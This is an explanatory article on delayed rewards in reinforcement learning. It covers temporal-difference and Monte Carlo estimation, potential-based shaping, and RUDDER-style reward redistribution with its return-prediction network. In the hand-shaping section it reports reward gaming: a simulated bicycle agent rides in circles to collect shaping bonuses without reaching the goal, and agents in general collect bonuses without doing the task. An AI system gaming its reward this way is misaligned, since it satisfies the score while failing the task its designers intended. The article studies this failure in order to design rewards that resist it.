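# Reward redistribution and learned credit assignment as substitutes for reward shaping

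## Delayed reward, hand-designed bonuses and the search for a replacement

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Researchers have used it to play board games and video games, control robots and steer stratospheric balloons. In many such tasks the reward comes late. In chess, for example, there is no win or loss to score until the game ends. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of molecule design, where a program makes a series of changes to a molecule before anyone can evaluate the property it was supposed to improve. The program must then work out which of the changes deserve the credit.

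The traditional remedy for delayed reward is for a designer to add small bonuses for steps that look like progress. Agents often find ways to collect the bonuses without doing the task. Reward redistribution and learned credit assignment are attempts to replace these bonuses with an estimate, learned from the agent's own experience, of how much each step contributed to the final score.

### The basic terms

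The program that learns is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, which may be zero. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities for each state. An episode is one complete run, and the return is the sum of all rewards in it. If the only reward comes at the end, it is a terminal reward and equals the return. Many algorithms also use a discount factor, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its size. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

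*On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, by Arumugam and Griffiths, describes a test called the umbrella problem, which helps explain the remaining terms. At the first step, the agent sees a weather forecast and chooses whether to take an umbrella. It then passes through a long chain of states in which nothing it does matters. If it rains at the end, the agent gets a positive reward if it has the umbrella and a negative one if it doesn't.

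Suppose rain is certain, the two rewards are +1 and −1, $\gamma = 1$, and the current policy takes the umbrella half the time. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from that state onward under the policy, so the first state has value 0. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards, which is +1 for taking the umbrella and −1 for leaving it. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. These values would be enough to choose the better action, but the agent has to estimate them from episodes.

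*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the difficulty back to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" and asked how to distribute the credit among them. He thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit would work only where the decisions are more or less independent of one another. Credit here means the share of an outcome attributed to one action or step, a notion that is still informal. The survey quotes half a dozen later restatements of Minsky's question, which express similar ideas but lead to different formulas. Arumugam and Griffiths add that the standard theoretical measures of learning algorithms, such as regret (how far the agent's policies fall short of the best one, summed over all episodes),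 contain no identifiable point at which credit assignment comes in.

### Why a late reward is hard to learn from

There are two classic ways to estimate a value, and a long delay hurts both.

Monte Carlo estimation waits for the episode to end and averages the returns that followed a given state or action. The average is unbiased, but each return also depends on chance events in the rest of the episode. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) proves that the variance of a Monte Carlo estimate is the sum of the variances of the partial trajectories that make it up, so longer episodes add more terms to the sum.

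Suppose that in the umbrella problem, each of 100 intermediate steps adds a random gain or loss with variance 1, all of it delivered at the end. The umbrella still makes a difference of two points, but the return now has a variance of 100, so the random steps typically move it about ten points from its mean. Averaging over $n$ episodes divides the variance by $n$, so the agent needs about 400 episodes in which it took a given action to reduce the typical error of its estimate for that action to half a point.

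Temporal-difference learning, or TD, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, does not wait for the end. After every step it moves the estimate for the current state a little toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the update as

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,],$$

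where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Only a single step's worth of luck enters each target, which keeps the variance small. The price is bias, because $V(s_{t+1})$ is itself only a guess, and at the start of training usually a bad one. On short problems this is a good bargain: in Sutton's own demonstration, a random walk over five states, TD converged faster than Monte Carlo.

On long problems with a terminal reward, inaccurate value estimates take many episodes to correct. In a chain of 20 states with a reward of 1 at the end, all estimates starting at zero, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first episode changes only the last state's estimate, raising it to 0.1. The second episode raises the estimate for the state before it to 0.01. The first state's estimate stays at zero until the twentieth episode, when it rises to $10^{-20}$. Even though the chain has no randomness or choices, that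 estimate takes roughly 200 episodes to get halfway to the correct value.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number of TD updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay, and that under Monte Carlo the number of states affected by a delayed reward can also grow exponentially. In the chain above, the wait grows only in proportion to the length (about $N/\alpha$ episodes for $N$ states). The exponential growth in TD updates must therefore depend on something besides the delay, and it seems safer to read it as a result about hard cases than as a general law.

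Eligibility traces are the usual compromise between the two methods. The agent keeps a fading mark on each recent choice, and when a reward arrives, it updates each choice in proportion to its remaining mark. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how fast the marks fade, with one-step TD at $\lambda = 0$ and Monte Carlo at $\lambda = 1$. Randløv's (1998) Danish article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") gives a typical half-life of about 35 steps. At that rate, a choice made 350 steps before the reward keeps around a thousandth of its mark. Arumugam and Griffiths object that this credits actions for being recent, which turns the fallacy of *post hoc, ergo propter hoc* into an algorithm. In the umbrella problem, the only step that affected the reward gets less credit than any of the steps that had no effect.

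### Hand shaping and the circling bicycle

If the reward comes too late, a designer can use hand shaping, which trains the agent on the original reward plus bonuses the designer has chosen for intermediate steps.

The best-known failure comes from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whose agent rode a simulated bicycle. At each step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, how fast the tilt was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. The agent first had to learn to balance, with a penalty for falling over as the only signal. Randløv explains that when the agent falls after several small turns in alternating directions, it is very hard to tell which turns were at fault and which had been helping. The longest ride in the first 151 attempts of one run was seven metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before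 it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then set the agent the harder task of balancing and riding to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected the bonus on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. They wrote that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". Klassen (2016) reproduces the passage in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

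Klassen illustrates the mistake with a small example. A bicycle moves along a short row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right. A move right followed by a move left now earns $(-1+3) + (-1) = +1$. If the episode has no length limit, going back and forth earns more than any finite prize at the end. The learning algorithm is working properly when it finds this policy, because it is the best one for the reward the designer wrote.

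### Bonuses that cancel

The solution is to penalize the return move by as much as the outward move is rewarded. In Klassen's example, a move to the right earns a bonus of 3 and a move to the left incurs a penalty of 3, so a round trip loses 2 points, just as it did before the bonus was added.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, the potential, and pays a bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ equal to $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. This is potential-based shaping. Over an episode of $T$ steps the discounted bonuses telescope:

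$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]
&= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\\
&= \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)\\
&= -\Phi(s_0)\quad\text{if the end state has potential } 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. The same holds from any later state onward. Shaping turns $Q(s,a)$ into $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and $V(s)$ into $V(s) - \Phi(s)$, so the advantage of every action is unchanged.

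Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make the best policy suboptimal. Other bonuses may still be harmless, but without that knowledge the designer can't be sure of this in advance.

Shaping can be safe without being helpful, since the theorem holds even for a useless potential. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, because the shaped values would then all be zero, leaving nothing to propagate. But a designer who had those values would not need to train an agent, so in practice people approximate them. For a grid world in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used the negative of a rough estimate of the steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This works because distance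 is a fair measure of progress on a grid, but a good potential for a half-finished molecule is much less obvious.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the size of the external rewards, and that shifting the potential by a constant can improve it. With $\gamma$ below 1, adding $c$ to the potential of every state but the last adds $(\gamma - 1)c$ to every bonus except the final one. This shift doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it makes actions the agent has tried look better or worse than those it hasn't, so the agent explores differently.

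Arjona-Medina and colleagues make the more basic objection that potential-based shaping leaves the original reward at the end, so learning can still be exponentially slow. To show this, they built a task in which an agent makes 20 moves on a grid and only the first two matter. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. They tested three forms of shaping with three potentials each, and all of them learned far more slowly than the method the paper proposes. Because the task was designed to expose this weakness, the results are weak evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere. They do show that preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it quickly.

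### A learned signal in place of a guess

Both kinds of shaping rely on a designer's idea of progress, fixed before training begins. Ren and colleagues give this as their reason for learning per-step rewards instead. They cite the bicycle and other cases in which hand-designed rewards led to unwanted behaviour, and argue that a designer can hardly foresee every side effect. In their method, the agent fits a model of per-step rewards to its past episodes, improves its policy using that model, collects new episodes and fits the model again. The learned rewards are therefore checked repeatedly against the returns the agent actually gets, while a designer's bad guess can go uncorrected for the whole of training.

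This is a reasonable aim, but an episode's return doesn't determine the reward for each step. A return of 6 over three steps fits step rewards of 2, 2 and 2, but also 0, 6 and 0, or 10, −4 and 0. More episodes narrow the possibilities but may not leave only one, and a step that merely tends to occur in successful episodes can get credit for causing the success. The problem in the bicycle example also applies here, since an agent trained on a model's output will drift toward whatever the model overrates, just as it would if a person had made the error.

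The question has become more pressing with language models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning. Arumugam and Griffiths point out that such a model may generate hundreds or thousands of tokens (word fragments produced one at a time) and then receive a single binary reward for the whole sequence.

Reward redistribution replaces the delayed reward with new per-step rewards meant to add up to the same return, and an ordinary algorithm then learns from those. The objective is preserved if the new rewards satisfy return equivalence, which means that every policy keeps its original expected return. Other methods keep the original reward and change only the estimate of how much each action contributed to it, for instance by calculating how much more likely the action becomes once the outcome is known. Errors in these estimates can slow learning or steer the agent toward worse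 actions, but they don't change the objective, as errors in redistribution can.

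## The view that moving reward is safe if the total is kept

Arjona-Medina and colleagues split an action value into the expected immediate reward and the expected later rewards. The later part makes TD slow and Monte Carlo noisy when reward is delayed. If it were always zero, an agent could judge an action by averaging the immediate rewards that followed it. RUDDER (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards") tries to make the later part zero by moving reward to earlier steps. Their central claim is that moving reward is safe if every episode keeps its total, because the best policies then stay the best.

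RUDDER compares the problem to a business that repairs and sells pocket watches. The owner knows the sale price of a brand but not what repair and delivery will cost. Once the owner knows the average delivery cost, they can add it to each repair bill and use past repair bills to decide whether the brand is worth repairing.

### Why the best policies survive

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A redistributed reward often doesn't fit this model, because rewarding an improvement requires information from the previous step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore define a sequence-Markov decision process. The next state still depends only on the current state and action, and the policy depends only on the current state, but the reward may depend on the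 whole sequence of states and actions.

Take two such processes that differ only in their rewards. Let $\tau$ be the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, $\tilde G$ its return under the original rewards and $G$ its return under the new ones. The two processes are strictly return-equivalent if

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid\tau]=\mathbb{E}[\tilde G\mid\tau]\quad\text{for every episode }\tau,$$

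and return-equivalent if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde G]\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The first condition uses an expectation because a reward can be random even when the states and actions are fixed. The second condition is weaker. Suppose a fair coin toss, visible in the state, adds or subtracts a point in every episode, whatever the agent does. Removing this reward changes every episode's return but doesn't change any policy's expected return.

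A reward redistribution is a fixed procedure that spreads an episode's return, or its expected return given $\tau$, over the steps. It satisfies the strict condition by construction, and the rest of the proof is short. The probability that a policy produces a particular episode is

$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(s_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

No reward appears in this formula, so the new rewards leave the probabilities as they were. (A policy that took its last reward as an input would break this step.) Averaging the returns over all episodes gives

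$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid\tau]=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde G\mid\tau]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde G].$$

Every policy gets the same score under the new rewards as under the original ones, so the same policies are best under both.

The argument needs few assumptions and extends to other settings. The expected returns don't have to match, as long as the new ones are a strictly increasing function of the old ones. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same result for teams of agents, using the strict condition. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, prove it for tasks where the agent sees only part of the state and its policy may use everything it has observed so far.

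RUDDER's learning algorithms assume $\gamma=1$. When rewards are discounted, a redistribution has to preserve the discounted total. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that earns 1 point after 100 steps is worth less than one that earns 0.5 at once. If a redistribution moves the late point to the first step without shrinking it, the first policy wrongly looks better. Wang and colleagues, who move rewards later instead of earlier, show that a reward delayed by $k$ steps must be multiplied by $1/\gamma^k$, which nearly triples it when $\gamma=0.9$ and $k=10$.

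Their purpose was to build harder tests for agents with memory, and the results show that the theorem implies little about how fast an agent learns. In one of their tasks, longer delays worsened performance after a million training steps, although the best policy was the same at every delay. In a pole-balancing task, performance did not fall steadily as the delay grew. Two return-equivalent tasks can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, which is also the reason for redistributing reward.

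The theorem also allows redistributions that would be useless for learning. For example, a procedure could wait for the episode to end and then assign the whole return to the first step. This would preserve every total, but many algorithms evaluate an action by its reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end, and after the first step this would be zero whatever the agent did. RUDDER's theory avoids the problem by using causal redistributions, in which the expected reward for a step depends only on what has happened up to then.

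Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning", which claims more than they prove. Their theorem establishes where the optimum lies but doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will reach it, and they acknowledge elsewhere that learning can settle on a policy that isn't optimal. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same group, cites a later proof that RUDDER's learning methods converge under common assumptions, but convergence alone doesn't guarantee that the agent ends up with the best policy.

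### Where the reward should go

Among all the redistributions that keep the total, the theory singles out those that remove the delay completely. Let $r(s_t,a_t)$ be the expected reward immediately after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and let $\kappa(s_t,a_t)$ be the expected sum of all the rewards after that one. The action value is then

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\kappa(s_t,a_t).$$

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal for a policy if $\kappa$ is zero at every step before the last. "Optimal" here refers only to the delay in reward, so the policy itself may still perform very badly.

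This condition almost dictates what the step rewards must be. Suppose that the original task pays only a terminal reward, and that each new reward depends on the current state and action and the ones just before. Write $\tilde Q$ for the action values of the original task and $h_t$ for the expected new reward at step $t$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde Q(s_t,a_t)&=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde G\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t]\\
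&=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t]\\
&=\sum_{i=0}^{t}h_i+\kappa(s_t,a_t)\\
&=\sum_{i=0}^{t}h_i.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the original task has given no reward yet, so the whole return is still to come, and because what follows depends only on the latest state and action. The second line follows from strict return equivalence. If the two returns are equal for every complete episode, their averages over all the ways of completing a partial episode are also equal. The third line splits the new return into the reward the agent has received and the reward it can still expect, and the last line sets the expected future reward to zero.

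The step rewards up to step $t$ therefore add up to the action value at step $t$. Subtracting the same equation for the step before leaves

$$h_t=\tilde Q(s_t,a_t)-\tilde Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad h_0=\tilde Q(s_0,a_0).$$

Each step's reward is the change in the expected final score. Conversely, if rewards are assigned this way, the expected reward at every later step is zero. This is because the original task gives no reward before the end, so the action value at one step equals the average of the action values that may follow it.

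Patil and colleagues extend this to step rewards that depend on more of the past. Differences in action value still remove the delay, and no other rewards do so if the expected future reward depends on the past only through the current state and action. Without that condition, other optimal redistributions may exist.

With an optimal redistribution, learning becomes a matter of taking averages. The average reward after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

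$$r(s_t,a_t)=\tilde Q(s_t,a_t)-\psi(s_t),$$

where $\psi(s_t)$ is the average of the previous action value over all the ways the agent gets to $s_t$. Every action in a state has the same $\psi$, so it drops out when the agent compares them, and the advantages are those of the original task. The agent faces what is known as a contextual bandit problem, in which each choice has its own immediate payoff and no effect on the expected payoffs of later steps.

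Such rewards usually don't fit an ordinary Markov decision process, because the reward for a step can depend on how the agent reached its current state. Suppose that state X leads to a final score of 1 and state Y to a score of 0. A safe action always leads to X and is worth 1, while a gamble leads to X or Y with equal probability and is worth 0.5. An agent in X then receives a reward of 0 if it took the safe action, but 0.5 if it took the gamble. The 0.5 arrives one step after the gamble, so it is credited to whatever the agent does in X. This adds noise but doesn't bias the comparison between the actions available in X, because the gamble's outcome affects all of them equally.

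### A key, a wait and a door

Suppose an agent picks up a key or leaves it, waits one step, then opens a door or doesn't. The return is 1 if it has the key and opens the door, and 0 otherwise. At first it makes each choice at random, with equal probability for both options.

Picking up the key has an action value of 0.5, since the agent will go on to open the door half the time. Waiting with the key is also worth 0.5. Opening the door with the key is worth 1 and not opening it is worth 0. Without the key, everything is worth 0. Taking differences gives these step rewards:

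| Episode | Key | Wait | Door | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Takes the key and opens the door | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Takes the key, doesn't open the door | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Leaves the key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals match the original returns. After the agent takes the key, its expected future reward is $0+\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(-0.5)=0$. It is also 0 after the wait, and without the key all later rewards are 0. The return can only be 0 or 1, so the action value is the probability of success, and each step's reward is the change in that probability. The agent gets its reward for the key immediately, and if it later fails to open the door, it keeps that reward and gets $-0.5$ at the step where it fails.

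Now suppose the agent has learned to always open the door. Taking the key, waiting with it and opening the door are each worth 1, so the optimal step rewards for success become 1, 0 and 0. The environment and the sequence of actions are the same, but all the credit has moved to taking the key. More generally, if the agent opens the door with probability $p$, the step rewards are $p$, 0 and $1-p$ for a success, and $p$, 0 and $-p$ if the agent takes the key but doesn't open the door. The expected future reward after taking the key is $p(1-p)+(1-p)(-p)=0$ for any $p$.

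So the optimal credit for an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. If it opens the door one time in ten, picking up the key gets a credit of 0.1. If it never opens the door, picking up the key gets no credit, and the agent has to discover the door before it has any reason to pick up the key.

This makes a common description of the method slightly misleading. Patil and colleagues also use a key and a door, in a figure where both events raise the expected return. They say that redistribution aims at the differences in action value for an optimal policy. But in a task without chance events, an optimal policy is certain to succeed from the start, so its action values don't rise when it gets the key or opens the door. These events each earn a reward only if the agent might still miss them or if chance affects the outcome.

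A redistribution also goes out of date as the agent improves. If the agent now always opens the door but still gets the old rewards of 0.5, 0, 0.5, its expected future reward after taking the key is 0.5 instead of zero. The total is still right, so the best policy hasn't changed, but some of the delay has come back. Arjona-Medina and colleagues adjust the redistribution gradually during training. They also describe correcting it directly by estimating the remaining delay $\kappa$ and adding its change, $\kappa_t-\kappa_{t-1}$, to each reward. Here $\kappa$ is 0.5 after the key, 0.5 after the wait and 0 after the door, which gives corrections of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The corrected rewards are 1, 0, 0, so the expected future reward after the key is zero again. The corrections sum to zero, so the total stays the same.

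### Correcting a wrong prediction

In practice nobody knows the action values, so RUDDER trains a neural network to predict the final return at every step and pays the agent the change in the prediction. A wrong prediction would spoil the total. RUDDER therefore adds one more reward after the last step, equal to the actual return minus everything it has paid so far:

$$R_{\text{comp}}=\tilde G-\sum_{t=0}^{T}h_t.$$

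Suppose the network overrates the key. It predicts 0.8 after the agent takes the key and again after the wait, then 0.9 if the agent opens the door and 0.2 if it doesn't. A success earns 0.8, 0 and 0.1, plus compensation of 0.1. A failure at the door earns 0.8, 0 and −0.6, plus compensation of −0.2. The totals are again 1 and 0, and strict return equivalence holds for any predictor, however bad.

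The size of the compensation shows how much of the delay remains. A network that always predicts zero gives no reward along the way, so the compensation is the original reward at the original time. Patil and colleagues report that their method, which scores an agent's progress by comparing it with successful demonstrations, may likewise fall back on a single reward at the end if the demonstrations have no strategy in common. A predictor can also make learning harder than it was with the original reward. If it gives a reward of 0.8 for a worthless action and the 0.8 is subtracted at the end, the agent must carry that correction back across the whole delay before it stops choosing the action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list such spurious rewards among RUDDER's limitations.

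Chance affects the compensation too. Suppose opening a door reveals a treasure worth 1 half the time. A perfect predictor outputs 0.5 after the agent opens the door, so the compensation is either 0.5 or −0.5, with an average of zero. With a perfect predictor, one could avoid this noise by leaving out the compensation and rewarding the agent only with the expected return. Early in training, however, RUDDER cannot distinguish bad luck from a bad prediction, so it keeps the compensation.

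In some experiments the team spread the compensation evenly over all the steps instead of adding it at the end. This keeps the total exact, but it can mislead an algorithm that uses the reward-to-go. For example, in a ten-step episode, the predictor might assign 0 to the first nine steps and, at the tenth, 0.5 to action A and 0 to action B, although A leads to a return of 0 and B to a return of 0.2. If the compensation is added at the end, A receives 0 and B receives 0.2. If it is spread evenly, the tenth step gets only a tenth of it, so A receives 0.45 and B receives 0.02. The worse action now has the higher reward-to-go, because the rest of the compensation went to steps before the choice.

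### Potential-based shaping as a special case

Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat potential-based shaping as a special case of redistribution. The shaping bonuses cancel over an episode, except for the potentials of the first and last states. Adding a dummy state with zero potential at each end of the task removes those potentials too. Every episode then keeps its original return, which makes the shaped task strictly return-equivalent to the original.

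The same is true of two variants in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state. Look-ahead advice adds a bonus equal to the potential of the next state and action minus the potential of the current ones. It isn't causal, because the bonus depends on an action the agent hasn't taken yet. Look-back advice adds the current potential minus the previous one, which has the same form as an optimal redistribution.

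The paper's objection that shaping leaves the original reward at the end applies to all three. Its proof that learning can then be exponentially slow shows that the first update to reach an action value $i$ steps before the end is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward. This factor is the $10^{-20}$ in the earlier chain of 20 states. Later updates are much larger, so the proof alone shows that learning starts very slowly, but not that it needs exponentially many updates.

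Shaping and redistribution are also more similar than the complaint suggests. Any redistribution that rewards each step according to the past and corrects the total at the end is potential-based shaping, with a learned potential that can depend on the whole episode so far. The potential of a partial episode is the total reward given so far, and it returns to zero when the episode ends. Each new reward then equals the original reward plus the change in this potential, and the last change, combined with the original reward, is exactly RUDDER's compensation. This doesn't contradict the proof by Ng and colleagues that other bonuses can change the best policy, because that proof concerns bonuses that depend only on a single transition.

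Shaping can still leave a long delay, depending on the potential of the final state. The last bonus subtracts this potential from the original reward, so if the potential predicts the return well, little reward is left at the end. But if the designer uses the negative distance to the goal as the potential, it is close to zero when the agent arrives, and the agent still receives nearly all of the terminal reward there.

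Bad potentials may not fully explain why shaping lagged far behind RUDDER in the 20-move test. The team based all three potentials on the reward redistribution, so the shaping methods had information about which moves mattered. Look-back advice with a potential that exactly matched the redistribution would have produced the same rewards as RUDDER. Either the potentials did not match it exactly, or part of RUDDER's lead came from how it learned from the rewards. Its main version in that test averaged the immediate rewards, whereas look-back advice used a TD method that passes values back step by step.

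## Finding the steps that matter by predicting the return

RUDDER treats credit assignment as a prediction problem. It trains a network to predict the returns of finished episodes, then derives each step's reward from how much that step contributed to the prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this return decomposition. Because the return of a finished episode is known, the network can be trained with ordinary supervised learning, without guessing what the agent will do next.

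Predicting the return tends to reveal the important steps because they affect it most. In the key-and-door task, a network that ignores the key can't distinguish most successes from failures, but ignoring the wait doesn't make its predictions worse. The network therefore learns the largest changes in expected return first. Patil and colleagues argue that these changes are rare in complex tasks, since the expected return stays nearly flat until the agent completes a sub-task and then jumps. They add that finding the largest jumps speeds up learning considerably, even when the predictions are poor.

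### Training the predictor

RUDDER's predictor is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. Learned gates control what enters the cells. After each step $t$, the network outputs a prediction $g_t$ of the final return, and the reward for the step is $g_t-g_{t-1}$.

A network without memory could also predict the return from each state, but it would make each prediction separately, with a different error, and each change in the error would become a false reward. An LSTM's prediction stays roughly constant unless something new enters its memory. When consecutive predictions are wrong, they are usually wrong in the same direction, so most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

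For the Atari experiments, the team trained the network on a weighted sum of errors:

$$L=(\tilde G-g_T)^2+\tfrac{1}{10}\Big[\tfrac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}(\tilde G-g_t)^2+L_e+L_a\Big].$$

The first term is the error of the last prediction, and the sum is the average error over all steps. $L_e$ is the error in predicting the network's own output ten steps ahead, and $L_a$ covers auxiliary predictions, such as the reward over the next 50 frames.

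The last prediction has the most weight because it is the easiest to get right. By then only the reward itself is still uncertain, so an error there is a fairly clean sign that the network missed something earlier. Training passes the error back through the memory cells to the step where the missed event occurred, and the network learns to store that event. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that their project began with a failed attempt to use an LSTM directly as a value function. In a later comparison, RUDDER had already solved a task while the LSTM's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as values, because the jump in the prediction at the key event was enough.

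### Three ways to divide a prediction

The team considered three kinds of contribution analysis. One takes the differences between consecutive predictions, and the other two divide up a single prediction made from the whole episode.

Integrated gradients compares the network's output $F(x)$ with its output for a neutral baseline input $\bar x$, often all zeros. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and adds up the effect of each component along the way:

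$$c_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+u(x-\bar x)\big)\,du .$$

The contributions $c_i$ add up to $F(x)-F(\bar x)$. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network from the output. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed, until the whole amount has reached the inputs.

Both methods use the whole episode, so the credit for a step can depend on what happened after it. Suppose a perfect predictor for the key-and-door task computes $F=k\times d$, where $k$ is 1 if the agent takes the key and $d$ is 1 if it opens the door. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the key and the door 0.5 each after a success. If the agent takes the key but doesn't open the door, the key gets no credit. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same results under the rule for products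 that the paper prefers. Differences in prediction give the key 0.5 whether or not the agent later opens the door.

Under integrated gradients, an agent that opens the door half the time therefore gets an average of 0.25 for taking the key, although the key is worth 0.5. The other 0.25 is still delayed until the door, and the key's reward varies with a choice the agent hasn't made yet. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer prediction differences mainly because of this extra variance, which can exceed that of the original task. With prediction differences, all the remaining randomness goes into the compensation at the end.

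They also considered and rejected plain sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. An action can be essential to the outcome even when a small change to it would make no difference.

### When the last state gives everything away

A network can predict the return perfectly and still credit the wrong step. In a Markov decision process, the state has to include everything that affects later rewards, so the last state and action are enough to predict a terminal reward. In the key-and-door task, every state records whether the agent has the key, so a network can predict the return from the state at the door and ignore the step at which the agent picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem, because the later state already accounts for the return and the earlier action adds nothing to the prediction.

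Their solution is to train the network on the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears in the input only once, when the agent picks it up. To predict the return at the end, the network has to store that event when it happens, and its prediction changes at that step.

The argument assumes that the differences are statistically independent, but in many tasks they are not. If the door opens only for an agent with the key, the network can infer the earlier pickup from the door opening and again ignore the pickup itself. The loss terms for early predictions help because they reward the network for using information as soon as it appears. For Atari games, the team used the pixel difference between consecutive frames but added the full current frame, which reintroduces some of the later evidence. They found explaining away in at least one game.

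### Keeping the rare episodes

The predictor can learn what leads to a high return only if its training data include high-return episodes. Such episodes may be very rare early in training, and they would soon drop out of the data if the network trained only on recent experience. RUDDER therefore keeps a lessons buffer of up to 128 stretches of play. It ranks them by how badly the network predicts them and how far their returns are from the average, weighted equally. A new stretch replaces the lowest-ranked one if it ranks higher. The network trains most often on the stretches with the largest prediction errors. Training doesn't start until the buffer holds at least 32 stretches and the agent has obtained different returns.

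RUDDER also uses what the paper calls safe exploration to find late rewards. For part of an episode, the agent picks at random among all actions whose probability under its policy isn't too low. This produces unusual play without the obviously bad moves that would end the episode early.

Each stretch in the buffer is 512 steps long, and the network treats the start of a stretch as the start of an episode. RUDDER relies on the agent's ordinary value estimate for rewards beyond the end of the stretch. The LSTM therefore can't directly assign credit across longer delays, which limits the Atari version on the long-delay problems the method is meant for.

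### The artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks, each to expose a weakness in an existing approach. They ran 100 trials of each task (the appendix gives 300 for the first) and counted the episodes needed to learn the task, usually defined as reaching 90% of the best possible return. The agents stored their action values in a table, and RUDDER used a simplified LSTM without the lessons buffer or safe exploration.

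The first task, Grid World, is meant to be hard for TD methods. An agent can run away from a time bomb or try to defuse it. Each step towards the bomb gives a small negative reward and each step away gives a small positive one, but an agent that reaches the bomb has a 50% chance of a large reward at the end. The agent has to learn that this late reward outweighs the small immediate ones. RUDDER was faster than Q-learning, Monte Carlo estimation and Monte Carlo tree search at every delay.

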